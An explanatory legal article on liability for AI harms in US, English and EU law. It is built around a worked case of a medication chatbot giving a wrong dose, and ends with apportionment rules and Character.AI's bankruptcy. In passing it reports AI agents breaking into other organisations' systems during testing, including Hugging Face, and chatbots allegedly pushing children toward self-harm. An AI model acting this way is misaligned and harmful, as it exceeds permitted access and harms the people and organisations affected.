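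### The distribution platform

In most American states, strict product liability can apply to companies that sell or distribute a defective product, not just its manufacturer. An app store could therefore be liable even if it knew of no defect. Its main protection is Section 230, a 1996 federal law that prevents courts from treating an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information that somebody else provided.

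Section 230 helps model providers and app builders much less than it helps distribution platforms, because a language model generates its own output rather than simply passing on somebody else's information. Stan reports that courts have rejected Section 230 defences for chatbots.

Whether a platform can be held liable depends largely on whether the complaint is about publishing or design. In *K.G.M. v. Meta*, a California case about social media's effects on a young user, the judge held that Section 230 protects decisions about what to publish but not about how a service works. Claims about beauty filters, features that maximise engagement and weak age checks could therefore proceed, as *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* explains. The jury ordered Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, to pay compensation and punitive damages. A useful test of whether a complaint is about design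 is whether someone can state it without referring to any particular piece of content.

*Anderson v. TikTok* (2024) concerned a ten-year-old girl who died after TikTok's algorithm recommended videos of the "blackout challenge", in which people choke themselves until they lose consciousness. The federal appeals court for Pennsylvania and neighbouring states held that the recommendations were TikTok's own expression, so Section 230 did not protect them. The court suggested that Section 230 might have applied if the girl had searched for the videos herself. Other appeals courts have protected recommendation algorithms, and the Supreme Court has not resolved the disagreement.

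No court appears to have held an app store or a model hub liable for another company's AI product. *Garcia* might have been a test case, since people had downloaded Character.AI more than ten million times from Apple's and Google's stores, and the app was rated suitable for children of 12 and over until August 2024. But Garcia did not sue Apple, and she sued Google for helping to build the app, not for running the store. App stores are not necessarily immune, but anyone suing a distribution platform would have to ask a court to take a new step.

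D failed in three ways, and Section 230 could affect them differently. The two complaints D ignored are probably the weakest basis for a claim, because the user would be arguing that D should have removed the app, and deciding whether to remove other people's material is what publishers do. D would make a similar argument about the missing documents, because checking apps before listing them is also a decision about what to publish.

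The medical listing is more promising if D chose the category or added a medical badge. The user could then argue that the label was D's own statement, made without the checks that its rules required. If B chose the category, D would have a good argument that it merely displayed B's information. *Anderson* could also help if D's algorithm recommended the app to the user, but less clearly if the user found it by searching.

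An aiding and abetting claim looks difficult because D offered B the same service as other app makers, and the complaints alone may not prove that D actually knew the app was defective. Even if the user overcame all these defences, they would still have to show that the injury would not have happened if D had refused the app.

### English law

English courts have decided very few cases about AI harm. The main guidance is the *Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms*, which the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published in final form in July 2026. Sir Geoffrey Vos, a senior judge, chairs the taskforce, and a team of barristers drafted the statement. It does not bind the courts (Stevens & Bolton, *UKJT Legal Statement on liability for AI harms*, 2026), but it may influence them, since they have often cited the taskforce's earlier statements on other technologies (Whittaker, *Who is liable if AI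 goes wrong?*).

The taskforce expects contracts to settle most disputes between companies, and negligence to be the main alternative where no contract covers the loss. Strict liability is less useful in England than in the EU. Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026) explains that the Consumer Protection Act 1987 probably covers an AI-powered fridge but not standalone software. The user would therefore probably have to prove that P, B or D was careless.

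*You could be liable for not using AI* (Mandagere, 2026) describes how the statement applies the duty of care to the example of software that reads medical scans. The developer may owe patients a duty if it knew, or should have known, that errors were likely, that radiologists would find them hard to detect, and that they would cause harm. The argument for a duty is stronger against B, because a radiologist is trained to spot a bad reading, and a patient who sees a dose on a phone usually isn't trained to spot a wrong one.

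Developers of general-purpose models may owe a duty when foreseeable use leads to foreseeable harm. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* adds that they will not usually be liable for unforeseeable harms further down the chain. P would find it hard to call the wrong dose unforeseeable after its own tests had found dosing errors. Those tests also weaken another defence the statement recognises, that a reasonable programmer could not easily have predicted how the software would fail.

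A developer doesn't necessarily avoid liability because its AI system acted autonomously. The drafters compare an autonomous AI system with a child, whose independent actions usually don't break the chain of causation between an adult's carelessness and the harm. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* reports that the more a system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable.

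English courts can help a victim who cannot prove exactly what happened. If a company carelessly failed to keep records, a court may judge the victim's evidence generously and the company's critically. Missing logs could therefore count against B if it should have kept them. If several wrongdoers together caused the damage but none was a but-for cause on its own, a court may accept that each made a "material contribution" to it. A court might also accept proof that a company materially increased the risk, if the AI system's opacity makes it scientifically impossible to know what would otherwise have happened. English courts developed that approach for workers exposed to asbestos, and the statement suggests only that judges might extend it to AI.

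The statement's hospital example concerns a different kind of duty, which lawyers call non-delegable. An NHS trust, a public body that runs hospitals, buys a diagnostic tool from a developer, and a defect in the tool harms a patient. The trust can't avoid liability by blaming the developer, because diagnosis is part of the care it has taken on. It can give the work to another company but remains responsible if that company does it carelessly. *What's new in the UKJT's final legal statement on civil liability* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) explains that the trust could then seek a contribution from the developer under a 1978 Act, unless their contract prevents it.

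If an English hospital had given patients the medication chatbot as part of their treatment, the user could sue the hospital under its non-delegable duty without first working out whether P or B was to blame. In the worked case the user got the app from D's store, so there is no hospital to sue. B probably does not owe a non-delegable duty, because such duties are rare.

D is again the hardest company to hold liable. English law has no protection as broad as Section 230, but it seldom makes a company liable merely for failing to stop another company from causing harm. The user's best argument is that D took on some responsibility by presenting the app as medical and breaking its own rules for medical apps. The two complaints would help show that D knew about the risk.

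The user's claims against P and B are therefore fairly strong, while the claim against D is uncertain. The rest of the worked case assumes that a court finds all three companies liable and that each company's failure contributed to the injury, so that the loss can be divided among them.

### Proposals in the US Senate

Congress could change some of these tests. In autumn 2026, senators from both parties pushed to make both makers and users of advanced AI models civilly and criminally liable when someone misuses the models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. The senators were particularly concerned about cyberattacks by AI agents, and argued that liability would give companies more reason to prevent such attacks.

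The proposal focuses on misuse, so it is a poor fit for the medication chatbot, where the user asked an ordinary question and nobody was trying to cause harm. In a cyberattack, though, if both makers and users were liable, a model provider could not avoid responsibility just by blaming the customer who deployed the agent, nor could the customer avoid it just by blaming the model.

A separate bill, the AI LEAD Act, would apply federal product liability to AI, which could reduce the uncertainty about whether an app like B's is a product. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* reports that the bill includes a finding about teenagers who died after chatbots exploited them. Critics worry that vague liability rules could deter start-ups, and say that existing laws such as Section 230 already give some protection. Supporters reply that gaps in current law let companies avoid responsibility.

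The Section 230 argument isn't convincing for companies like P and B, whose model and app together produced the harmful advice. It is stronger for companies like D.

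## Claiming under the EU Product Liability Directive

The EU's Directive 2024/2853 treats software as a product and does not require proof of carelessness, so an injured user can avoid two of the hardest arguments in the American cases. The user must still show that the directive covers the product and the harm, sue the right companies, prove a defect and overcome the companies' defences.

### Does the directive apply?

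The directive applies to products first supplied in the EU after 8 December 2026, regardless of when the injury occurs. The original text covered products supplied after 9 December, and the 1985 directive it replaces covers only those supplied before 9 December, so neither would have covered a product launched on that day. The EU corrected the date in May 2026.

An older app can still come under the new rules. The directive's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, treat a substantially modified product as a new one, even if the modification was a software update. Replacing the model behind a chatbot might count as a substantial modification. This example avoids that complication by assuming that B is an EU company that launched its app in January 2027, using a version of P's model released at the same time.

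The app is a product whether it runs on the user's phone or on a server. But information is not a product, so the directive doesn't cover the content of an e-book. In the 2021 Krone case, the EU's Court of Justice held that wrong health advice did not make a newspaper a defective product. Bertuzzi (2024), in *OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic could face civil liability in EU*, expects AI companies to cite that case and argue that a model's output is also information.

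The comparison with a newspaper health column is weak because the column is fixed text, while the chatbot's software generates a new answer to each question. Under the recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable if that behaviour causes harm. Still, as in *Garcia*, the user would do better to base the claim on the missing drug-table check than on the wording of the chatbot's answer.

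IAPP's *AI as product vs AI as service* objects more broadly that AI resembles a professional service, where the victim must usually prove a lack of care, because its results depend on the skill of its engineers, the quality of the data and the conditions of use. That is a reasonable argument about what the law should be, but the directive treats software as a product. The user can also bring a negligence claim under national law.

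Only individuals and people who have taken over their rights, such as heirs, can claim. The directive covers death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, unless the owner used it only for work, and loss of data that the owner did not use for work. According to Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, the old EUR 500 deductible for property damage disappears.

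The directive does not cover purely financial losses. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand is liable without fault for injuries, but not for money the agent loses. The directive also does not cover discrimination or privacy breaches on their own, so it would not help a rejected job applicant like Derek Mobley.

The user's loss of 900 results from a personal injury, so the directive covers the part made up of medical bills and lost earnings. Compensation for pain and suffering depends on national law.

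### Which companies can the user sue?

Article 8 lists the companies that can be liable, starting with the manufacturer of the defective product. Here that is B, which developed the app and put its name on it. Freshfields notes that the provider of an AI system will typically be its manufacturer. B is also liable for defects in the components it built into the app, so the user could recover from B even if the only defect was in P's model.

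The maker of a defective component is also liable if the component made the whole product defective. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it is liable as a manufacturer. For example, a clinic would be liable if it rewrote B's app without B's involvement and offered it to patients.

If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the user can also sue the product's importer and the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU. If neither exists, a firm that stores and ships the product may be liable, though this hardly matters for an app. Suppose P is American. The AI Act requires most model providers from outside the EU to appoint a representative there, and that representative might be liable for the whole 900 under the directive.

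D is in a much better position, because a distributor is liable only if the user cannot identify a responsible company in the EU, asks the distributor to name one, and receives no answer within a month. The distributor can also answer by naming another distributor that supplied it.

A platform that merely connects buyers and sellers is liable only if it also presented the product in a way that would lead an average consumer to think that the platform, or a trader under its control, supplied it. Michot and Kristensen (2026) call these conditions strict in *The New EU Product Liability Reform*.

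If the user writes to D on 1 March and D replies on 20 March with B's name and address, D owes nothing under the directive. If the store page already identifies B, the user has no reason to ask D who B is. D's medical listing, its missing documents and the two ignored complaints make no difference, because liability here doesn't depend on fault.

The directive allows separate claims under national law, where D's carelessness would matter. *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a survey of national legislation by the law firm Reed Smith, reports that Denmark proposes to keep its own fault-based rules for distributors. Once the victim has proved the defect, the damage and the causal link, a Danish distributor must prove that it did not make the product dangerous. D might be able to prove this, since it never altered the app.

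If B were outside the EU and D were the first to supply the app in the EU, D would be the importer, and the user could claim the whole 900 from D. Even if D were only a distributor, it could not protect itself by naming a manufacturer in Texas, because the manufacturer it names must be in the EU.

### Is a model reached through an interface a component?

B's app probably sends each question to P's servers and displays the answer, rather than containing P's model. Since the directive does not apply to services as such, P could argue that it sold B a service, not a component.

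The model is better classified as a software component. The recitals treat software as a product even when customers access it over a network, and a component can be intangible and connected to the finished product rather than built into it. Bertuzzi suggests the model could also be a "related service", meaning a digital service without which a product could not perform one of its functions, such as the traffic data in a navigation system. B's chatbot could not answer anything without P's model, so the model fits this definition too.

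Related services count as components, but being classed as a related service could still affect P's liability. Article 8 imposes liability on the "manufacturer" of a defective component, while the directive's definitions list the "provider of a related service" separately. P could argue that Article 8 leaves service providers out, so only B is liable for what the service does. That reading would defeat the recitals' stated purpose of extending strict liability to related services because they affect a product's safety as much as its physical parts do. A court would probably treat P as a component manufacturer even if it provides a related service, but no court has decided the point.

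P might also object that the model is not within B's control because B cannot inspect or change it. But under the directive, a manufacturer controls a component if it integrated the component or agreed to its integration, and B integrated the model itself. The recitals exclude internet access because a manufacturer cannot control it in this sense. If the user had connected the app to a model they chose, B might not be liable for that model, but its developer could be, because the model is a product in its own right.

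P might not be liable if it had given the model away, because the directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. If the exclusion applied, B would be liable for the model's defects and the user would have no product claim against P. The exclusion does not cover a company that charges for its software or, in most cases, takes personal data in exchange.

### Getting evidence and proving the claim

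The user may at first have only the conversation on their phone and their medical records to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link. Under Article 9, a claimant who makes a plausible case can ask the court to order disclosure, and those records could be enough to meet that test. B might then have to produce its logs, and P its test results on dosing errors.

The court can order a company to disclose only the evidence that is necessary and proportionate. It must consider trade secrets, and can protect them by, for example, allowing redactions or limiting who may attend a hearing. It can also require a company to compile its data into a form that the claimant can understand. The companies can also request evidence from the user, such as the rest of the conversation.

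Article 9 covers evidence held by the parties to the case, and national law governs what anyone else must disclose. A user who sues only B may therefore never see P's test results, which is a good reason to sue both companies even though B alone could be liable for the full amount.

If a company fails to disclose evidence as ordered, the court presumes that its product was defective. Michot and Kristensen point out that the directive doesn't define such a failure. National courts will have to decide, for instance, whether a company that hands over incomplete logs has complied.

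Whether a product is defective depends largely on the safety that people are entitled to expect. In Bertuzzi's article, Andrew Tettenborn, a law professor in Swansea, asked what that means for a program "that learns by itself". The question is hard for many AI products but easier for a medication chatbot, because a drug table gives the right dose.

The recitals also state that a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, so B would probably be liable even if it had left the warning in place. B's decision to remove the warning therefore matters less here than in a negligence claim.

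If direct proof is difficult, the user can rely on the presumptions in Article 10. The court presumes a defect if the product obviously malfunctioned. The recitals give the example of a glass bottle that explodes in normal use. A dose 100 times too high might qualify, but a slightly excessive one probably would not.

For B, the presumption that follows from breaking a mandatory safety rule would depend on the medical device rules until the AI Act's high-risk duties start in August 2028. Bertuzzi suggests that a model provider such as P might trigger the presumption by failing to tell app builders about its model's relevant limitations. P would reply that this is a duty to provide information, not a safety rule. Bertuzzi expects defects to be much easier to prove in applications than in models, because the AI Act regulates applications more strictly.

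Once a defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is typical of that defect, such as an overdose injury after a wrong dose.

Another presumption is meant for technically complex cases. If proving the defect or the causal link would be excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant only has to show that the defect or link is likely. Claimants suing over an AI system do not have to explain how it works or why that makes causation hard to prove. Christiane Wendehorst, a law professor in Vienna, told Bertuzzi that the provision is a "loose cannon" because nobody can predict how national courts will apply it. Reed Smith adds that Finland and Sweden have proposed wording that may make the presumption easier for claimants to use.

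The companies can rebut all these presumptions. B could escape liability by proving, for example, that the user never took the recommended dose.

### The companies' defences

Article 11 lists the defences, and the company relying on one must prove it. The most important for P is the component maker's defence, under which P is not liable if the defect in the finished product is attributable to that product's design or to instructions P received from the product's manufacturer.

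P would say that B caused the problem by offering a general model as a dosing adviser without checking its answers against a drug table. The user would reply that the model itself produced the wrong dose, and that P knew about such errors and told nobody. Both companies contributed, and Article 11 doesn't specify whether the product's design must be the only source of the defect. A court that read the defence broadly could free P entirely, leaving B liable for the whole 900. The narrower reading seems better, because the directive is meant to let a victim claim from both manufacturers when a defective component ends up in a product. The rest of the worked case assumes that P's defence fails.

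A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after it released the product. This defence does not apply if the defect comes from software, or a lack of safety updates, within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer that can still update a product retains control of it. If P updated its model in March 2027 and the new version made more dosing errors, P could not avoid liability by showing that the model was safe in January.

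If B had retrained the model, P might argue that B had substantially modified it outside P's control. According to Bertuzzi, P would find this hard to prove while it was still supplying updates. Scévole de Cazotte of the US Chamber of Commerce's Institute for Legal Reform told him that the directive's idea of control ignores how software works, because software keeps developing and its features depend on how people use it. The objection has some force for a general model, since P cannot foresee every use, but less here because P had tested the use that caused the injury.

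Companies can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the scientific and technical knowledge at the time. P's own tests rule out this defence for P. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible, not what B knew, so it is not enough for B to plead that it never saw those tests. B could also have found the errors by comparing the chatbot's answers with a drug table. Member states may drop this defence. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude it, while Germany keeps it for most products.

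### Who pays the 900

If P and B are both liable, Article 12 makes them jointly and severally liable, so the user can claim the full 900 from either company, but no more than 900 in total. The next table shows the most the user could claim from each company under the directive, in thousands of euros.

| Situation | P | B | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| B is in the EU, and D names it in time | 900 | 900 | 0 |
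| P proves that the app's design was at fault | 0 | 900 | 0 |
| P supplied a free, open-source model non-commercially | 0 | 900 | 0 |
| B is outside the EU, and D imported the app | 900 | 900 | 900 |

Neither company can reduce its liability to the user by showing that someone else contributed to the harm. If a hacker exploits a product's security flaw and injures someone, the manufacturer still owes the victim full compensation. Likewise, the two complaints D ignored don't reduce what P and B owe. The user's own carelessness could, for example if they had failed to install an update that would have corrected the dose.

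Neither national law nor a contract can cap the user's claim. If P's terms limited its liability to the fees B had paid, that limit would not apply to the user.

Article 14 provides for recourse against other companies liable under Article 8. The distribution platform is not one of them in the main case, so the model provider or app builder would need some other basis in national law to recover anything from it. A three-way division of the loss therefore depends on the platform being liable under national law.

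The directive makes one exception to recourse, for small software suppliers. A manufacturer that builds a supplier's software into its product can agree not to seek recourse against the supplier, provided the supplier was a micro or small enterprise when it put the software on the market. The EU defines a small enterprise as having fewer than 50 staff and a turnover or balance sheet of at most EUR 10 million. Partner and linked companies count towards these limits, so a large firm's small subsidiary does not qualify.

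If P were a 20-person start-up with such an agreement, the user could still collect 900 from P, which could then claim against B. But if B had paid the user, B could recover nothing from P.

Large model providers do not qualify for this waiver, but Bertuzzi suggests that they may ask app builders for similar ones in their licences. National contract law would determine whether those waivers are valid. Bertuzzi also warns that small app builders may pay for defects that came from a much larger supplier.

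The user has three years to sue, starting when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. The claim also expires ten years after the product's launch or its last substantial modification. This ten-year limit rises to 25 years if the injury was slow to appear.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In September 2022 the Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive as a companion to the product directive, to cover claims based on fault. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*, it would have let courts presume causation and order AI providers to disclose evidence under certain conditions. It would have helped people whose losses fall outside the product directive, though it would not have created strict liability.

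The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would drop the proposed AI Liability Directive because it saw "no foreseeable agreement" (Mason Hayes & Curran, *AI Liability*). Parliament was divided too, and its internal market committee rejected the proposal by 32 votes to 15 in May 2025 (Agence Europe, *MEPs deem directive on AI liability "premature" and "superfluous"*). Axel Voss, the German conservative who led Parliament's work on the text, warned of a "Wild West", and supporters of the proposal blamed pressure from the tech industry (Bird & Bird, *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn*). The Commission formally withdrew the proposal on 6 October 2025.

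The dispute resumed in October 2026, after AI agents broke into other organisations' systems during testing. In a Strasbourg debate on 22 October, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted an act that also covers the testing and development of AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). She compared AI companies with the maker of an exploding phone charger, whom everyone would expect to pay.

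Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in the AI Act and that more regulation would leave European developers further behind American and Chinese ones. Jozef Síkela, speaking for the Commission, blamed national governments for the lack of agreement. He added that the AI Act and the product directive already cover some aspects of liability (Soares, 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*).

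Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist who helped negotiate the AI Act, told Soares's outlet that the Act's fines can punish a company without compensating anyone. That is a strong answer to Kokalari, but the phone charger example is less convincing, because under the new directive someone injured by a defective chatbot can already sue its maker without proving fault, just like someone injured by a charger.

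The directive leaves a wider gap for other harms. Hugging Face, the AI company that OpenAI's agents broke into, could not claim under it because it is a company, and neither could a person who lost only money. Both would have to rely on national law and, in many cases, prove fault. Mozilla describes the result as fragmented rules across 27 member states. Mozilla also published Botero Arcila's proposal for shared liability based on fault, with an easier burden of proof and stricter rules in some cases.

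A better argument for waiting than the one about the AI Act is that the product directive is only just starting to apply, and nobody yet knows how many victims it will leave without a remedy. The Commission must review it by 9 December 2030, but that is a long time to wait if the gaps are as large as Benifei believes.

### National law in December 2026

Individuals normally claim under the national law that implements the directive, and many countries are late. By Reed Smith's count in late summer 2026, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished implementing it. Twelve states had draft laws, with Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands the furthest along. Seven had taken first steps, and five, including Spain and Greece, had made no visible progress. According to Januschewsky, the Austrian government had still not sent a bill to parliament on 4 December, five days before the deadline.

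Under the directive, member states generally may not give victims more or less protection than it provides, so the national laws implementing it should be similar. Michot and Kristensen still expect some claimants to look for the most favourable country to sue in, because national procedures differ.

A victim could be without the new rights for a while if a member state misses the deadline for implementing the directive. Under general EU law, an individual cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company. If B's app injured an Austrian user before Austria had passed its implementing law, the user would have to rely on the existing Austrian statute, which the courts must interpret in line with the directive as far as its wording allows. If that claim failed, the user might be able to claim compensation from the Austrian state for missing the deadline.

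## Making sure the victim is paid: joint and several liability

After a court has held P, B and D liable, one of them may be unable to pay its full share. Under joint and several liability, the companies that can pay must cover the rest of that share. Under several liability, each company owes the user only its own share, so the user loses whatever an insolvent company can't pay.

Under both rules, each company finally bears its own share of the cost if all three can pay and any company that has paid too much can recover the excess from the others. The phrase "jointly and severally liable" concerns only what the victim may collect from each company, though people sometimes read it as a finding that the companies are equally to blame.

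Suppose a court assigns 30% of the fault to P, 50% to B and 20% to D. Their shares of the 900 are then 270, 450 and 180. Suppose also that B has stopped trading and has no assets or insurance.

### What the user can collect

Under several liability, the user collects 270 from P and 180 from D, a total of 450, or half the loss. The user did nothing wrong but bears more of the loss than either solvent company.

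Under joint and several liability, which the EU directive also uses, the user can collect all 900 from P, all 900 from D, or part from each.

Many American states use a compromise in which a company owes the whole loss only if its fault reaches a threshold, and otherwise owes only its own share. The most common thresholds are 50% and 51%, according to Nguyen and colleagues, and some states use 60%.

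These thresholds don't help the user in the worked case, because the only company with at least half the fault can't pay. The user again collects 450. A threshold protects a victim only if the company most at fault is solvent. If the shares were 55% for P, 25% for B and 20% for D, a 50% threshold would make P liable for the full 900. With a 60% threshold, P would owe 495 and D 180, so the user would collect 675.

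A small change in the percentages can therefore greatly increase what a company owes. If a company owes the whole award once its fault exceeds 50%, P would owe the user 441 at 49% and 900 at 51%. A jury that knew this might adjust its percentages to reach the result it wanted.

Nguyen and colleagues tested that possibility by teaching some of their mock jurors one of these rules and showing them the money at stake as they entered percentages. The jurors rarely moved anyone across a threshold. Those who did gave reasons unrelated to the rule, so asking jurors about their motives may not reveal the effect. The experiment took place online, with no lawyers arguing over the percentages. Nguyen and colleagues also cite Best and Donohue's study of real verdicts, which found that juries were less likely to assign a victim more than 50% of the fault in states where that would bar any compensation.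 That correlation may have other causes.

### The spread among American states

Joint and several liability was the traditional American rule for an indivisible harm, but most states have restricted or abolished it since the 1980s. The next table applies some of the current rules to the worked case, assuming that 600 of the loss is financial, such as medical bills and lost earnings, and 300 is for pain and suffering.

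| Rule for ordinary negligence | Example states | User collects |
|---|---|---|
| Joint and several liability | Maryland, Massachusetts, Virginia | 900 |
| Whole loss from a company with at least 25% of the fault | Illinois | 900 |
| Joint and several liability for financial losses only | California | 750 |
| Whole loss from a company with more than 50% of the fault | Minnesota, Texas | 450 |
| Whole loss from a company with at least 60% of the fault | New Jersey, Pennsylvania | 450 |
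| Several liability | Arizona, Florida, Kansas | 450 |

In Illinois the user can collect everything from P, whose 30% is above the threshold. D's 20% is below it, but D could still have to pay all the medical bills, because Illinois keeps joint and several liability for medical costs. In California the user collects the 600 of financial loss in full, but can collect only 90 from P and 60 from D for pain and suffering.

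Several liability usually doesn't limit a company to its own share of the damages if it harmed someone intentionally or acted with others under a common plan. A company that knowingly helped another commit a wrong may also have to pay the other company's share, which is one reason to plead aiding and abetting, as Garcia did against Google.

An app is usually available in every state, so one user could collect 450 and another 900 from the same companies for the same injury, depending on which state's law applies.

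### Who covers the missing 450

Suppose the user collects all 900 from P. P has a right of recourse, but its claim against B is worthless. If D has to reimburse P only for D's own share of 180, P bears 720, although its own share is only 270. If the user had instead collected everything from D, D could recover 270 from P and would bear 630. Under this rule, what P and D each end up paying depends on which of them the user chose to collect from.

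The solution is to reallocate B's missing 450 between the solvent companies. In *Paradise Valley Hospital v. Schlossman* (1983), a California appeal court held that solvent defendants should divide such a share in proportion to their own fault. The ratio of P's fault to D's is 3 to 2, so P bears another 270, for a total of 540, and D bears another 180, for a total of 360.

Another way is to divide the missing amount equally. *Joint Tortfeasors* (Kornhauser and Revesz, 1998), a survey of the economics, explains that recourse shares usually follow either comparative fault or an equal division among the defendants. If P and D split only the missing 450 equally, each takes on another 225, so P bears 495 and D 405.

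| Who covers B's share | P bears | D bears | User bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user (several liability) | 270 | 180 | 450 |
| P, because the user collected from P | 720 | 180 | 0 |
| D, because the user collected from D | 270 | 630 | 0 |
| P and D, in proportion to fault | 540 | 360 | 0 |
| P and D, by head count | 495 | 405 | 0 |

Proportional reallocation seems the best of these. It pays the user in full, and the result doesn't depend on which company the user chose to sue. A head count is easier to apply but treats D as harshly as P, even though the court found that P was more careless. The European Group on Tort Law's principles also reallocate in proportion to responsibility. Germany's Civil Code makes the other debtors cover the share of one who can't pay.

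The American Law Institute's Restatement (Third) of Torts sets out five alternative sets of rules rather than choosing among the states' approaches. One set combines joint and several liability with reallocation. If a defendant shows that it can't collect another defendant's share, the court spreads that share over all the remaining parties, including a victim who was partly at fault.

In the worked case the user is blameless, so the restatement gives the same 540 and 360. But suppose the user had 10% of the fault, perhaps for ignoring an obviously strange dose, and P, B and D had 30%, 40% and 20%. The user would bear 90 for their own carelessness, and B's unpaid 360 would be split 3:2:1, adding 180 to P's share, 120 to D's and 60 to the user's. The user would then collect 750, compared with 810 under joint and several liability without reallocation and 450 under several liability.

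An insolvent company often pays part of what it owes. If B's estate paid 90 of its 450 in the original example, 360 would be missing. Reallocating that amount proportionally would bring P's share to 486 and D's to 324.

### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Insolvency is a real risk for companies in B's position. Character Technologies, which Megan Garcia sued over her son's death, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026 under Chapter 11, which lets a company keep operating while it reorganises or sells its business. Earlier in the year, it had agreed to settle five cases, including Garcia's, according to Egypt Independent's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026), a republished CNN report. Other suits remained, including some alleging that its chatbots pushed children towards suicide and self-harm, according to The News International's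 *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026).

In a court filing, Character.AI blamed its bankruptcy on high costs as well as "potential litigation related liabilities" and its dealings with regulators, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). It spent USD 56.1 million on computing in the first eight months of 2026 and was still losing USD 8 to 9 million a month in August. According to Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, the filings describe a business that would have been unsustainable even without its legal problems. An app builder can therefore become unable to pay victims for reasons unrelated to their claims.

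The company auctioned its assets at the start of December. According to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), a firm called Smirks and Pangs won the platform with a bid of more than USD 32 million in cash and other consideration, and Disney won a licence to some of the technology, along with certain legal claims, for USD 20 million. The court was due to consider both sales on 7 and 8 December.

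The two bids total just over USD 52 million, not all of it in cash. The money has to cover more than the injury claims, since the company listed over 200 parties in its notice to creditors, according to Bot Mutiny. In an American bankruptcy, people with injury claims usually rank alongside other unsecured creditors, behind secured lenders and the costs of the case.

The company also asked to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, as far as bankruptcy law allows, according to *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). If the court agrees, the chatbots could continue under a new owner, while people injured before the sale would generally have to claim against what remains of the old company and any insurance it had. The filings that Bot Mutiny reviewed didn't cover how the bankruptcy would treat the lawsuits.

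This makes the other defendants much more important. A bankruptcy filing generally halts lawsuits against the bankrupt company but not against its co-defendants. In the families' cases, Google was the obvious solvent co-defendant. Fortune (2026) reported that in January 2026 both companies agreed in principle to settle, without disclosing the terms or admitting liability in the filings.

Suppose *Garcia* had instead gone to a verdict after the bankruptcy, and a jury had put 80% of the fault on Character Technologies and 20% on Google. Florida uses several liability in negligence and product liability cases, so unless an exception applied, Google would have owed only 20% of the damages. Garcia would have had to claim the rest in Character Technologies' bankruptcy. Under joint and several liability, Google would have owed all of the damages.

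When one liable company cannot pay, joint and several liability helps the victim only if another company is both liable and solvent. Bot Mutiny reports that Character Technologies had cut costs by adapting open-weight models, which anyone can download, instead of developing its own. If an app builder uses such a model and then goes bankrupt, the victim may have nobody else to sue, since the model's developer may owe nothing and the platform may be immune.

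### Which rule makes companies more careful?

Economists compare the two rules partly by their effect on care. In *Joint and Multiple Tortfeasors* (1980), William Landes and Richard Posner argued that under negligence it matters little how the damages are divided among careless companies. If courts set the right standard of care and a company that falls short expects to pay for the harm, every company will meet the standard, and there will be no damages to divide. They defended an old rule that barred a company that had paid the victim from recovering any of the money from the others, because such suits cost money without making anyone more careful.

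Kornhauser and Revesz developed a more detailed model in 1989. In their example, two firms dump hazardous waste at the same landfill, and each extra tonne does more damage than the last. If one firm is careful, joint and several liability makes the other pay for all the extra damage if it dumps too much. This would cost it more than it gained, so it is careful too. If both were careless, they would together owe more than they had gained, so at least one of them would do better by being careful.

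Several liability works less well in this model because it can make carelessness profitable. The careless firm pays only in proportion to its waste, and the victim bears the share of the harm attributed to the careful firm, which owes nothing.

This result depends on dividing the damage by quantity of waste. American several liability usually divides it by fault, so if P and D had been careful, B would have had 100% of the fault and owed the full 900. The objection is therefore stronger against a rule that divides damages by each company's causal contribution than against one that divides them by fault.

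Under strict liability, the two rules have the same effect on care if every company can pay, but neither gives companies enough incentive to take care. Suppose P always bears 30% of the cost of dosing injuries, and a test costing 100 would prevent injuries costing 200. P would save only 60, so it wouldn't run the test. Kornhauser and Revesz cite a proposal by Miceli and Segerson (1991) to charge each company for the additional damage it causes. That would correct the incentive, but in the landfill model the companies would pay more in total than the victim lost.

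Insolvency changes the comparison. Suppose B can pay nothing, P's share is 30%, and nobody else is liable. P can spend 150 on a safer model that would reduce the loss from 900 to 600. Under joint and several liability, a wealthy P would save 300 in damages, so it would make the change. Under several liability, it would save only 90, so it wouldn't.

But suppose P is a start-up with only 300 in assets, and the safer model costs 50. Under joint and several liability, P would lose everything whether the loss was 900 or 600, so it has no financial reason to buy the safer model. Under several liability, the safer model would cut P's bill from 270 to 180, so it would be worth buying. Kornhauser and Revesz call this a "domino" effect, because one company's insolvency leads another to act as if it were insolvent too.

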